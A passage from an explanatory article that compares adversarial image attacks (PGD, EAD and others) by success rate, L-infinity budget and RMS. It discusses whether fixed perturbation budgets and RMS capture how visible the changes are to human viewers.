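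| Attack | Largest change (0 to 1 scale) | RMS in levels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.80 | 121 | 99.9% |
| EAD, low confidence | 0.80 | 24 | 39.9% |
| EAD, medium confidence | 0.97 | 38 | 94.5% |
| EAD, high confidence | 1.00 | 53 | 99.6% |

The confidence setting works as it does in the Carlini–Wagner attack. When Sharma and Chen compared images from the first two rows, which have the same average largest change, the PGD digits were covered in noise and the EAD digits were much cleaner. They also found visible noise in PGD images at 0.3, the competition's official limit. So in these images, a perturbation that exceeded the limit could look milder than one that met it.

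The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers judged the pictures themselves rather than asking independent viewers. The cleaner images in their side-by-side figure came from the EAD setting that succeeded only 39.9% of the time, against 99.9% for PGD. EAD could nearly match PGD's success at higher settings, but its RMS then rose to 38 or 53 levels. MNIST digits are small white shapes on black, so the result may not carry over to photographs, where a few isolated bright pixels on a smooth surface could be easy to spot.

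### A test with fixed rules

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call such budgets "highly limited" and agree that these don't match real threats well. But they argue that a budget defines the conditions of a test. If researchers claim that a model resists changes of up to 0.3, only an attack within 0.3 can prove them wrong. They cite Sharma and Chen as an example of work that deliberately exceeds a defence's stated limit. They consider such work important because it can show that a defence has limited practical value, but it doesn't refute the claim that the defence works within its stated limit.

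They also argue that a model that can't withstand even small L∞ changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, while one that resists them may still fail against a rotation, a sticker or a sparse attack.

This is a good reply to the objection that L∞ models vision poorly, since a test can be useful without modeling vision, but the reply gets weaker as ε grows. A model that fails at 1 level, where viewers almost never notice the change, has a weakness that an attacker could exploit unseen. Failure at 16 levels shows less, because an attacker who has to escape notice might not be able to use those images.

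The reply also does not support papers that call a perturbation imperceptible just because it meets a budget. Zhao, Li and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as imperceptible to humans, but participants in their study flagged 42% of the altered images at the default budget.

Changes don't always need to be invisible. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the altered program has to keep working but nobody cares how much of the code has changed. Images that only a machine will see are similar. For such uses, the budget serves only to make tests comparable.

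### Whether RMS predicts visibility better

Unlike the budget, RMS separates noisy images from cleaner ones in some comparisons. In Sharma and Chen's comparison, the largest change averaged 0.8 for both attacks, but the noisy PGD images had five times the RMS of the cleaner EAD images. Among the attacks that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran at 16 levels, those with a higher RMS tended to have a worse LPIPS.

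The only relevant viewer test, in which ten people picked the most altered images from four attacks, partly supports RMS as a measure of visible change. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA had the highest RMS, and participants picked their images most often. But participants picked AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's (84% against 54%), even though AnyAttack had a slightly lower RMS (14.5 levels against 15.3). M-Attack-V2's RMS was about a fifth higher than M-Attack's, yet participants picked the two attacks' images almost equally often, although a test with ten participants could easily miss a small effect.

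The pattern of the changes probably explains the gap between AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. Fine noise spread over foliage can have the same RMS as a ghostly outline on a plain wall. A small but obvious mark can also have a low RMS. Turning a 10-by-10-pixel block from black to white in a 224-by-224 picture gives an RMS of 11.4 levels, less than many ordinary attacks produce at a budget of 16.

RMS is therefore a reasonable first guide to visibility when two attacks use the same budget and make similar kinds of change, but it can't show that either perturbation is invisible. A direct test would adjust several attacks to the same RMS, mix their images with untouched ones, and report how often viewers flag each kind as altered. If the rates differed widely, the pattern and position of the changes would matter more than their overall size.
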